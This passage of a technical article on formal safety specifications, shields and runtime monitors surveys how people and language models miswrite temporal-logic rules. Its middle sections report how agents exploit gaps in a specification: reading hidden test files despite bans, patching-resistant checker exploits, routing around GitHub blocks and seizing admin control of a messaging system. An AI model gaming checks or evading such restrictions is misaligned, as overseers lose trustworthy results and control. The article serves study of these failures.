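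| A horizon that is too short | G(approach → G[1,30] closed) | The barriers may open after 30 seconds, although a slow goods train takes 45 seconds to arrive. |
| Two rules that conflict | G(approach → X closed) ∧ G(car → X ¬closed) | If a train approaches while a car is on the tracks, every action breaks one of the rules. |

A formula can also forbid too much. The extra G in G(approach → X G closed) requires the barriers to stay closed forever after the first train approaches.

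In the first four cases, the synthesis program reports no error. It computes a winning region for the formula as written, and the correctness theorem holds because no run ever breaks that formula. The proof that the barriers are closed whenever a train is on the crossing is still valid if a car is trapped behind them. Only the conflict can make synthesis fail, since no controller can keep both rules if a train and a car can arrive together. Even the conflict goes undetected if the designer assumes that they never arrive together, just as Minepump's designers assumed that high water and methane never occur together.

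### Writing formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found that the most common mistake people made when translating English into linear temporal logic was leaving out a G, the operator that means "always". The project began after two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker's short introduction to the logic contained an error, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

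The researchers collected answers in four rounds. In the first, 90 students in an applied logic course wrote and answered questions, and the researchers selected the most revealing questions. Three further groups translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula. The questions were about three coloured lights or a toy locomotive with an engine, a door and a headlight.

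The team later collected over 3,000 more answers. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, reports results from three university classes and a research symposium on temporal logic for AI. The table combines results from both papers.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
|---|---|---|
| 57 US logic students | 23% | 47% |
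| 29 researchers who had used the logic before | 15% | 28% |
| 11 US logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 22 UK students, 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| 18 UK students, 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| 24 symposium respondents | 20% | 34% |
| 31 US engineering students, before a lecture | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same class, after it | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different questions, so the rows can't be used to rank them. But every group made more mistakes in writing than in reading, and a shield's rule has to be written. The lecture seems to have helped only a little, although the questions after it were harder.

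Some of the mistakes would be dangerous in a shield. Asked for a formula meaning that x happens exactly once, a respondent might write

F(x ∧ X G ¬x)

which means only that there is a last time. If x is a dose from a drug pump, the formula permits ten doses, provided the pump eventually stops. The correct version is F x ∧ G(x → X G ¬x), which also forbids any dose after the first.

Other respondents assumed that a light stays as it is unless the formula mentions a change, but the logic contains no such default. The meaning of a formula can also depend on whether runs end. For example, G(X red) means the light is red from the second step onwards if the run goes on forever, but the formula is always false if the run ends, because the last step has no next step.

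Some of the errors came from ambiguous English. Eighteen of the wrong formulas from the 57 logic students matched a reasonable reading of the sentence that the researchers hadn't intended. For example, "Blue will turn on" may or may not imply that the blue light is off now. These students were also supposed to check only the syntax of their answers, and Greenman and colleagues note that a tool for checking the meaning might have prevented some errors.

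An online tutor now gives learners this kind of help by showing those who pick a wrong formula a sequence of states that distinguishes it from the right one. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,261 answers from about 254 users. About 23% were wrong, even though the questions were multiple-choice, and misunderstandings about G were again the most common cause.

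### Predicting what a rule permits

Even when a rule has been translated correctly, someone must judge whether the behaviour it permits is acceptable. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. Their 62 participants included 13 who were familiar with formal methods. Each saw the map of a capture-the-flag game and a rule in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical thresholds and time intervals to linear temporal logic. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win the game, some obedient plan would lose, or no plan could obey the rule.

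Participants each judged 30 cases and earned money for correct answers. They got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing among the three answers would get 33% right.

Participants saw some rules as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format made no significant difference to their scores, though they preferred the text. The length of the rule had no significant effect either, but none of the rules had more than 49 symbols. Participants who were more familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher (the rank correlation was 0.28), but they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

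People usually judged good rules correctly but misjudged most rules that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A safety reviewer who did this would approve a rule that also allowed a loss.

A follow-up study, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), tried to make people check rules more carefully. Its 55 participants each judged ten rules in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". One group just answered. Two other groups first had to draw routes that obeyed the rule, either three winning routes to support "valid" or one losing route to support "invalid". For one of these two groups, the software rejected any route that broke the rule.

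| Condition | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy weren't significant, but with 13 to 15 people in each group after exclusions, the study could have missed a real improvement of ten points. Overall accuracy was 65%, much higher than in the earlier study, but the chance of guessing correctly was also higher, at 50%. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100, the earlier study's average was about 18 and this study's was about 30.

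The routes hint at what went wrong. For bad rules, wrong answers came with properly drawn routes more often than right answers did. Participants understood the rule well enough to find three winning routes, then took these as evidence that every route would win. One participant used a better method: "I imagined my robot was “suicidal” and was trying to get tagged". If that robot couldn't get tagged, it could lose only by running out of time.

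These were abstract games played in a single session, mostly by people new to formal logic, so the percentages don't carry over to engineers reviewing a system they know. They are still evidence against the common claim that formal rules are easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made this claim about temporal logic, none of which had tested it on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

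### Language models as translators

In *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models translate English into linear temporal logic (LTL) formulas. They generated 1,475 formulas at random, described each in English in four ways, and asked models to recover the formula. An answer counted as correct if it was logically equivalent to the original. Claude Opus 4.7 got 68% right without examples and 69% with a few examples in the prompt. GPT-5.5 got 63% and 67%.

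Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. Random formulas with up to 80 operators and labels are harder than most real safety rules, but even on the simpler formulas of an earlier benchmark, the best score was only 76%. Newer models may well do better, but they would have to be very reliable because a specification usually contains several formulas. If each formula had a 95% chance of being right and errors were independent, ten formulas would all be right only about 60% of the time.

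Some of the English was faulty here too. Language models had written three of the four versions, and the researchers inspected those that no tested model translated correctly. They rewrote 29% of the paraphrases, which raised average scores by 9 to 11 percentage points. Because they inspected only the failures, the corrected scores may be slightly too high.

Real requirements, unlike random formulas, don't come with a known right answer. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 sentences from seven real requirements documents and collected 450 formulas from six models. They judged each formula by hand, using their own reference formulas only as a guide because a vague sentence can have several correct translations. They conclude that the models are becoming useful assistants for partly automated translation, which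 still relies on an expert, as their test did.

Correct specifications are harder to write in more demanding languages such as TLA+, which is used to describe concurrent systems. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) reports that at most 26.6% of model-written specifications had valid syntax and 8.6% were semantically correct. If both figures describe the same set of specifications, about two thirds of those with valid syntax are still wrong.

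A formula can also have the right logical structure and still give the shield the wrong rule because it uses the wrong label. The random formulas use placeholders such as "prop3", so they don't test whether a model connects a phrase like "the barriers" with the right label. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) tested this step separately and found it notably less accurate than the rest of the translation.

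Bayat and colleagues therefore include a human check. A program with fixed grammar rules turns the formula back into English, and the user has to approve the sentence before synthesis starts. This avoids a second translation by a language model and asks users to read rather than write, which Greenman and colleagues found easier. But the error in "approach → X closed" would appear in the English only as a missing "always", which users may well overlook, given the results of Siu and colleagues.

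### Assumptions that researchers leave out

People also have to write down the conditions under which a rule protects anyone. Li and colleagues surveyed which of these conditions researchers tend to state. They extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. The papers came from verification (43), control (36) and runtime assurance (25).

They first collected passages that state a guarantee or a condition for it, using cues such as "assume" and "provided that". They then developed a set of tags by repeatedly comparing the passages, and gave each passage one or more tags. Finally, they grouped the assumption tags into four categories. A second person coded 10% to 20% of the material to check consistency.

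| Category of assumption | Share of tags | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the model simplifies the system, and how faithful it is |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, human behaviour, faults, simulators |
| Physical | 18.7% | Actuator limits, timing, starting states |
| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensor noise, missed detections |

Safety was the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags, but perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the support for safety than for feasibility or performance. Assumptions specific to neural networks were rare. Papers usually treated a network like any other function in the model, which makes it hard to tell whether a guarantee depends on how that network behaves.

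Many papers may need an assumption that few of them state. If a paper takes the distance to an obstacle as given, its guarantee depends on a sensor, even if the paper never mentions one. Li and colleagues explicitly assume that at most k measurements are missing from any window of m. An engineer can test that condition on a real sensor, which isn't possible with an unstated assumption that the sensor works.

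Some of the low shares have other explanations. The survey left out research on human interaction, real-time scheduling and security, where assumptions about people, timing and attacks would be more common. Li and colleagues also warn that their broad tag for abstraction, which accounts for 35.5% of all assumption tags, may include some assumptions about sensing and neural networks. Authors short of space may also have tested conditions they didn't write down. Although the survey is good evidence of what papers contain, it is weaker evidence of what engineers check before deployment.

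Li and colleagues recommend that papers state their limits on sensor noise, delays and missed detections, and report how the guarantee changes when these limits are relaxed.

### Checks and what they catch

Software can catch some errors in a specification without human help. *Satisfiability and triviality checks* test whether any run satisfies a formula and whether any run breaks it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) applies such checks to machine-written formulas. These checks catch contradictions and rules that are true by logic alone, but each rule in the level-crossing table would pass on its own.

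*Vacuity checks* also use the model. To check G((approach ∧ fault) → X red), the program replaces "X red" with "false". If the formula still holds in every modelled run, no train in the model ever approaches during a fault, so the rule never applies. If the model includes motor failures but the installed software never sets the "fault" label, this check passes too. The engineer then has to break the motor in a test and see whether the software sets "fault".

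A *realizability check* can find conflicts between rules by testing whether any controller can keep them all whatever the modelled environment does. FRET, a requirements tool that Newcomb and Ochoa describe, translates structured English into logic and includes this check. For the crossing, the check would fail because a train can arrive while a car is on the tracks. The check can't detect a missing rule, because removing a rule never makes a specification harder to satisfy.

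Simulation can help people judge whether a specification is right. Falsification looks for runs that break the specification, but testing the specification itself requires a run that obeys every rule and that a person would still reject. For example, a simulated goods train that takes 45 seconds would show that the 30-second horizon is too short.

Hurley and colleagues suggest generating such borderline runs automatically. STL gives each run a margin, which measures how far the run is from breaking a rule. If a robot has to stay at least 2 metres from people and its closest approach is 2.05 metres, the margin is 0.05. Runs with small margins show a reviewer what the rule barely permits, which helps the reviewer find thresholds that are too lax. They are less likely to expose a forgotten hazard, because the specification sets no threshold for it.

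Another approach does not require the user to read or write formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program shows the user example runs, the user labels each as acceptable or not, and the program discards every candidate formula that disagrees. If each answer eliminated half the candidates, 20 answers would be enough to choose among a million. A single run with a later train could distinguish "approach → X closed" from the version with a G. The method works only if the right formula is among the candidates and the runs show what matters, since a user who sees only trains and barriers has no reason to think of cars.

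*Rules mined from data* can capture practices that experienced operators never write down, such as how early they close the barriers. The results can be hard to review. Siu and colleagues quote a learned formula that includes G[470,491](z < 1.69), and it takes some work to find out why z should stay below 1.69 during that interval. Mining also can't distinguish a rule from a pattern that held in the recordings by chance. If no car was on the tracks during any recorded approach, the program may learn G(approach → ¬car). This formula describes the recordings correctly, but using it as an assumption about the environment excludes the case in which the two barrier rules conflict.

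A program that reads only the formula and the formal model can't tell whether they omit a hazard. Two crossings can have the same formula and the same model, which doesn't include cars, even though one is on a road and the other is on a footpath that no car can reach. The program must give the same verdict on both, although only the road crossing needs a rule about trapped cars. The missing information has to come from outside the formal text, for example from accident reports, or from signallers and drivers who know the place.

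Hurley and colleagues cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than from errors in implementing them. If that is roughly right, review by people who know the domain deserves at least as much effort as the proof. Hurley and colleagues also propose testing people whose jobs involve finding loopholes, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. In both their study and Siu and colleagues' study, participants judged games in which the researchers had already defined what counts as losing, so neither study measured how often reviewers notice a hazard missing from the rules.

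## How optimising agents find gaps in a fixed specification

A hazard that is missing from the rules may never matter if the agent has no reason to go near it. But training makes an agent search for the plans that earn the most reward, and these may be ones the designers would have banned if they had thought of them. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's article on the AI alignment website Arbital, describes this problem. If developers forbid the plan an agent prefers, its next-best plan is often a close variant that the ban doesn't cover and that does the same harm.

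### One patch after another

The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness, measured as a state of the brain. At first it tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 units of utility for giving heroin. The AI switches to cocaine, then to a new drug that isn't on any list. When the programmers penalize it for administering any drug, it plans to build a separate machine to do it, then to pay people to do it, and then to advertise heroin. After one more patch it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and all seems well until it becomes capable enough to consider making brains produce their own opiates.

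Each patch ruled out the harmful plans the AI could find at the time. A test after the last patch would have found nothing wrong, because the AI was not yet able to find the next harmful plan.

These patches are penalties, so the AI could accept losing 100 units if heroin were worth more than that. A shielded agent can't accept a penalty in exchange for taking a banned action. However, *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* applies the same argument to an AI that maximizes reward subject to constraints, as a shielded agent does.

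The argument needs three premises:

- The agent still gains from the harm, or from something that comes with it.
- Some variants of the banned plan do the same harm without breaking the rule.
- The agent can find at least one of them.

The level crossing with the rule G(train → closed) could meet all three. If the agent's reward depends on trains running on time, it can avoid a delay by closing the barriers on a trapped car. The water tank's rule also leaves out a hazard, since the heater may scald someone. Scalding is still possible there, but an agent that controls only the valve won't seek it out because it gains nothing from hot water.

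The second premise fails in small domains. Arbital points out that in noughts and crosses, a programmer who bans the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is nearly equivalent to it. Chess has too many positions to check this way, but programmers can define a win exactly, so they don't need to keep patching the goal.

The correctness theorem for shields covers every agent, so a better optimiser can't break the rule as written. It can still exploit whatever the rule, the labels and the model leave out.

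### Coverage depends on who searches

Suppose an agent can choose among 100,000 plans, and the 1,000 that earn the most reward are harmful. A safety rule blocks 990 of the harmful plans and no others, which leaves 99,010 plans, ten of them harmful.

The rule reduces how often an agent picking at random from the available plans chooses a harmful one, from once in 100 picks to about once in 9,900. It makes no difference to an agent that always finds the plan with the highest reward, which picks a harmful one every time.

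Real agents fall somewhere in between. The table gives the probability that an agent chooses a harmful plan if it considers a number of randomly drawn plans and picks the one with the highest reward.

| Plans considered | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 64% |
| all | 100% | 100% |

The rule helps a great deal against a weak search. But if developers test it with an agent that considers 100 plans and later upgrade to one that considers 10,000, the risk rises from 1% to 64% under the same rule. An estimate of overall risk therefore shouldn't assume that blocking 99% of harmful plans prevents 99% of accidents.

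### When an incomplete objective becomes costly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a related result about objectives. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the agent's objective includes only J < L of them. The person's utility U increases with every attribute, and the agent's objective increases with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited by a condition C(s) ≤ 0, where C also increases with every attribute, so the agent eventually has to make trade-offs. All three functions are continuous, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

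According to their first theorem, if the optimisation settles at a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the agent could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that the specification includes.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being start at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. An agent maximizes only revenue and quality, raising them together while the other two fall together. The total first rises to a peak of 20, when all four attributes equal 5, and then falls to 14.1, when revenue and quality are at 7.07 and the other two are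 at zero.

This model can represent a shield as a higher minimum for some attribute. If the shield keeps diversity at 4 or above, the total ends at 17.0 instead of 14.1, but well-being still falls to zero.

The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited damage. For every utility level u, the set of states that respect the resource limit and have a utility of at least u must be compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this compactness condition holds if and only if complete optimisation of any incomplete objective can push utility down to any level u, provided the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. If the objective steadily approaches its highest possible value, utility stays at or below u. Otherwise, it repeatedly returns to u or below.

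The condition fails, for example, if utility is the sum of two attributes and the resource limit is that their sum can't exceed 10, because the agent can then trade one for the other forever without lowering utility. The theorem also assumes that the agent optimises completely. A weaker agent might stop while the recommender's total is still close to 20.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms by which this happens. *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarize them.

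| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is an imperfect guide to the goal, so the highest scores tend to include large errors. | A basketball team selects players by height alone. |
| Extremal | The measure follows the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. | Engineers use a braking model fitted at town speeds for a car at 200 km/h. |
| Causal | The measure and the goal are correlated, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal. | A lower gauge reading doesn't lower the water. |
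| Adversarial | An agent with a different goal manipulates the measure. | An agent tampers with the test that scores its work. |

Whether more search does harm can depend on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus an error ξ. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. For example, if G and ξ are independent and normal with the same variance, a plan that scores 10 points above the mean on M is on average 5 points above the mean on G, so plans with higher scores are still better on average. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the top scores, so beyond some point a plan with a higher score is likely to be worse.

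Adversarial cases are a more recent concern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes them as unlikely to affect its experiments, because the models were too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, but warns that this could change.

### How often agents cheat

Even simple learners can exploit an omission in a specification, and the early examples needed no strategy. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, recounts several that DeepMind researchers described in 2020. A simulated boat drove in circles collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race. A simulated claw hovered in front of a ball and fooled a human judge into thinking it had grasped the ball. People collected these cases because they were striking, so they don't indicate how often agents exploit omissions.

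Newer tests measure how often agents based on language models cheat, which researchers call reward hacking. Automatic checkers scored the agents' work, and written instructions or ordinary access controls, rather than formal shields, limited what the agents did. The results are therefore evidence about how agents search for gaps, but they don't measure how often shields fail.

In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's tests, covered 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are quite uncertain. For Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated in 4.1% of runs, the interval was 1.2% to 7.8%.

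One case Faisal describes closely resembles an omitted hazard. An agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. This achieved the stated goal but harmed something the goal didn't mention.

A perfect optimiser that cared only about its score would cheat whenever cheating raised that score. GPT-6.2 Astra rarely cheated, so a capable agent doesn't necessarily use every gap. We can't tell from the rate alone whether it failed to find the shortcuts or found them and left them alone, though leaving them alone would be more reassuring. Rogero finds mixed results across several benchmarks, so greater capability doesn't always mean more cheating. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models in another test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, cheated on cybersecurity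 tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked.

### Bans in words

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested whether a more specific ban prevents more cheating. Each of its 89 programming tasks had an added folder containing the reference solution and the tests, and software recorded any access to these files. Five agents attempted every task under each of five instructions. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent accessed the files.

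| Agent | No added instruction | General warning about shortcuts | Warning about a leak | Ban on solution and test files | Ban on reading the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

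Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because designers usually don't know in advance which shortcut an agent will find. With that warning, agents still cheated in between 12% and 60% of runs.

For GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, banning a kind of file worked better than banning one folder, though the differences (3 runs against 4 and 6 against 14) could be due to chance. One GLM-5.2 run under the folder ban is a small example of a nearest unblocked strategy. The agent noted that the wording covered one way of using the files but not another.

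Nothing enforced the instructions, so much of this cheating was disobedience. A shield would have blocked the forbidden accesses whatever the agent preferred. The counts also include runs in which the agent openly reported using the files, as Claude Opus 5 did in one case, and exclude shortcuts that didn't involve the folder.

Bans also failed to prevent cheating during training in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026). Four models learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on programming tasks, and bans in their instructions only delayed the cheating and made it rarer.

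### What happens after a patch

In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026), one agent looked for ways to pass a task's automatic checker without doing the work, and another patched the checker to block them. A further test confirmed that a legitimate solution still passed. The first agent then searched again, and the patches often led it to exploits it hadn't found before.

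They tried this on KernelBench, a set of tasks that require fast code for graphics processors. Before any patches, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 76% of its attempts to cheat and Claude Opus 4.7 in 61%. In the simplest version of the loop, a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, searched without access to the checker's code and stopped finding exploits after two rounds. Against the patched checker, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate fell to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's stayed at 61%, even though Flash could no longer find exploits.

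When Gemini 3 Flash could read the checker's code and the patching agents shared their fixes across tasks, the success rates of both stronger models fell to zero in 49 attempts each. At 95% confidence, each model's true rate could still be as high as 5.9%, and this bound doesn't cover other models.

The final patched checker initially also rejected every honest solution in the test. The loop had checked its patches against a single reference solution that didn't submit code in the usual way. After another round relaxed two of the defences, at least 92% of honest solutions passed and the attacks still failed.

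The method worked less well on 77 more varied tasks from Terminal Bench. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at cheating fell only from 39% to 17%, and the share of its honest attempts that passed fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the agent had to erase a file securely, but no patch could enable the checker to distinguish this from ordinary deletion. The weaker result fits the argument's second premise, since KernelBench tasks all share one checker and call for the same kind of answer, while Terminal Bench leaves room for many more variants.

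Zhong and colleagues told the searching agents to cheat, so their experiment shows what agents can find but not what they would choose to do. Rogero describes cases in which agents had no such instruction. When the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, agents tried other commands to get around this. OpenAI's models used an internal software system to pass messages and eventually gained administrator control of it. OpenAI revoked their access and patched the flaws, but days later the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.

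Agents can also copy a cheat from another agent instead of finding a gap themselves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If each of 256 agents had an independent 1% chance of finding a gap, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of them found it.

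Direct evidence from shielded agents is much scarcer. In one small simulated example, the Minepump agents pumped despite the methane once their shield stopped blocking them. The gap there came from a conflict between rules rather than a missing rule.

### Ways to close the gap or make it useless

In a comment on the Arbital article, a reader named Paul agrees that patching bad behaviours one by one is hopeless, so he doubts that anyone sensible would build a system that needed it. Shielded reinforcement learning is fairly close to the design he rejects, since the agent maximises a reward while a separate component rules out some of the ways to earn it. Patching is also common in practice. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using an agent to search a language model's training environments for exploits until it could no longer find any. The KernelBench results show that a stronger agent might still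 find some.

A rule about outcomes can cover ways of causing harm that nobody has thought of. The tank's limit of 100 litres applies to every sequence of valve settings. For the level crossing, "no train enters while a car is on the tracks" covers more than any list of barrier timings. Outcome rules work well if the sensors detect the danger early enough to prevent it and the agent can't influence their readings. If the agent can influence them, it may change the readings without preventing the harm, which is the causal form of Goodhart's law.

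The broadest outcome rule forbids the agent from changing anything its objective leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the objective values the others as the person does, every gain in the objective is an equal gain in the person's utility. But it is hard to keep many attributes constant when nobody has listed them.

Arbital itself recommends *allowing only known-safe actions*. Suppose reviewers examine 1,000 of the 100,000 plans, chosen at random, and have a 1% chance of wrongly approving each harmful one. If their errors are independent, the approved list has a 9.5% chance of containing a harmful plan. An optimiser would always find such a plan if the list contained one. The original rule also catches 99% of harmful plans, but it always leaves at least one for the optimiser to find. The drawback of the approved list is that the agent can't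 use the 99,000 plans that nobody reviewed.

Permitting only listed actions works best for short, repetitive tasks. Ten allowed actions can form 100,000 different five-step sequences, and a sequence can be harmful even if each action is safe on its own. A shield's list of allowed actions doesn't prevent this when the written rule omits the hazard, because the shield allows every action that satisfies the rule.

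Another approach limits how hard the agent optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites several works on this idea. In a simple version, the agent picks at random from the highest-scoring 1% of the plans the rule allows. In the search example, that group contains 990 plans, ten of them harmful, so the risk is about 1% per choice instead of 100%. This may be acceptable for a rare decision with limited consequences, but over 100 independent choices, the probability of picking at least one harmful plan is 64%.

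People can also stop the agent or change its objective while it is running. In the recommender example, stopping the optimisation when all four attributes reach 5 would give the best possible total of 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates guarantee improvement if each new objective covers the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, and if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the updates. Without the condition on waste, switching the agent off immediately gives the best worst-case outcome.

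*Changing the reward* removes the first premise. If harmful plans earned no more reward than others, even a perfect optimiser would choose one of the ten unblocked harmful plans only about once in 9,900 cases. In the level crossing example, the designers could stop rewarding punctuality while a car is on the tracks, but they would have to know about the hazard, and then they could also add it to the shield's rules. A narrow reward is more useful against unknown hazards. An agent that earns its full reward whenever the tank holds between 40 and 60 litres has little to gain from unusual plans, whereas an agent with a broad goal such as revenue has far more to gain, because many harmful plans also make money.

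## Monitors that test the model during operation

An agent that searches for unusual plans can also reach situations that the shield's model gets wrong. In the 2017 construction, the first reading that the model rules out then disables the shield. With a model monitor, the system may be able to detect the mismatch and respond.

### From a proof to a runtime check

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive the monitor from the same verified model as the safety proof. In their example, a controller sets the net flow f into a tank. The level x must stay between 0 and m, and at most ε seconds pass between decisions. The monitor checks each pair of successive observations:

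−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

Here x is the earlier level, x⁺ the level now, f⁺ the chosen flow and t⁺ the time between the two observations. The first part of the formula checks that the controller chose a permitted flow, and the second checks that the water responded as modelled. The rest checks that the level isn't negative and that the controller ran on time. Suppose m is 100 litres, ε is 2 seconds and the level is 96 litres. The controller may choose up to 2 litres a second. If it chooses 1 litre a second, the level two seconds later must be 98 litres, so a reading of 99 violates the formula.

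A theorem prover produces this formula from the claim that some run of the model leads from the first observation to the second. It removes the loop and solves the differential equation, which leaves only arithmetic conditions. These depend on the readings, so nobody can prove them in advance. Strauss and Mitsch describe the runtime check as finishing the proof with concrete measurements.

The correctness theorem follows by induction. If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of observations passes the check, the observations form a run of the model. The safety proof covers every run of the model, so the current state is safe. The monitor thus tests whether the real system has fit the model so far.

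The check still has to run correctly on a computer. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) used three theorem provers to turn verified models into executable controllers and monitors, and tested them on commodity robot hardware.

### Vetoing a command and noticing a departure

Mitsch and Platzer distinguish between monitoring the controller and monitoring the physics. A controller monitor examines each command before it reaches the actuators and replaces a forbidden command with a safe one, much like a shield. A model monitor also checks how the physical system responded, which it can do only afterwards. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) identifies this check on the whole model as a difference from the Simplex architecture, whose monitors check the safety of the control.

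Mitsch and Platzer simulated both monitors on a tank with a maximum level of 1 and a decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller set the inflow too high. The controller monitor rejected the command, and the fallback drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, a disturbance added 0.05 to the flow. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the command was fine. The model monitor raised an alarm at 14 seconds, and the fallback kept the level safe.

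The fallback succeeded because the tank still had room. By the time of the alarm, the disturbance had added 0.1 to the level. If the controller had chosen the largest permitted inflow at 12 seconds, the level would have reached 1.1 before the monitor could react.

Mitsch and Platzer therefore add a prediction monitor, which assumes that the real system deviates from the model by no more than a stated amount. If the flow can be off by up to δ, the controller may choose at most

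f ≤ (m − x)/ε − δ

With δ = 0.05, this always leaves the missing 0.1 free. The guarantee that the fallback will keep the system safe depends on this bound on the deviation. Without a known bound, the monitor still triggers the fallback at the first bad reading, but there is no proof that this is early enough.

*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) proves a separate recovery theorem for each kind of violation. If the controller makes a forbidden choice, replacing it before it takes effect preserves safety. If the physics departs from the model, the fallback would have preserved safety had it started at the last observation before the departure. The system detects the departure only at the next observation, so it needs a safety margin to use the second theorem.

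### Readings with errors

The monitor in the 2018 paper checks whether any true values within the sensor's error of the readings could satisfy x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺. If the readings themselves had to satisfy the equation, the check would fail at almost every step, because no gauge is exact.

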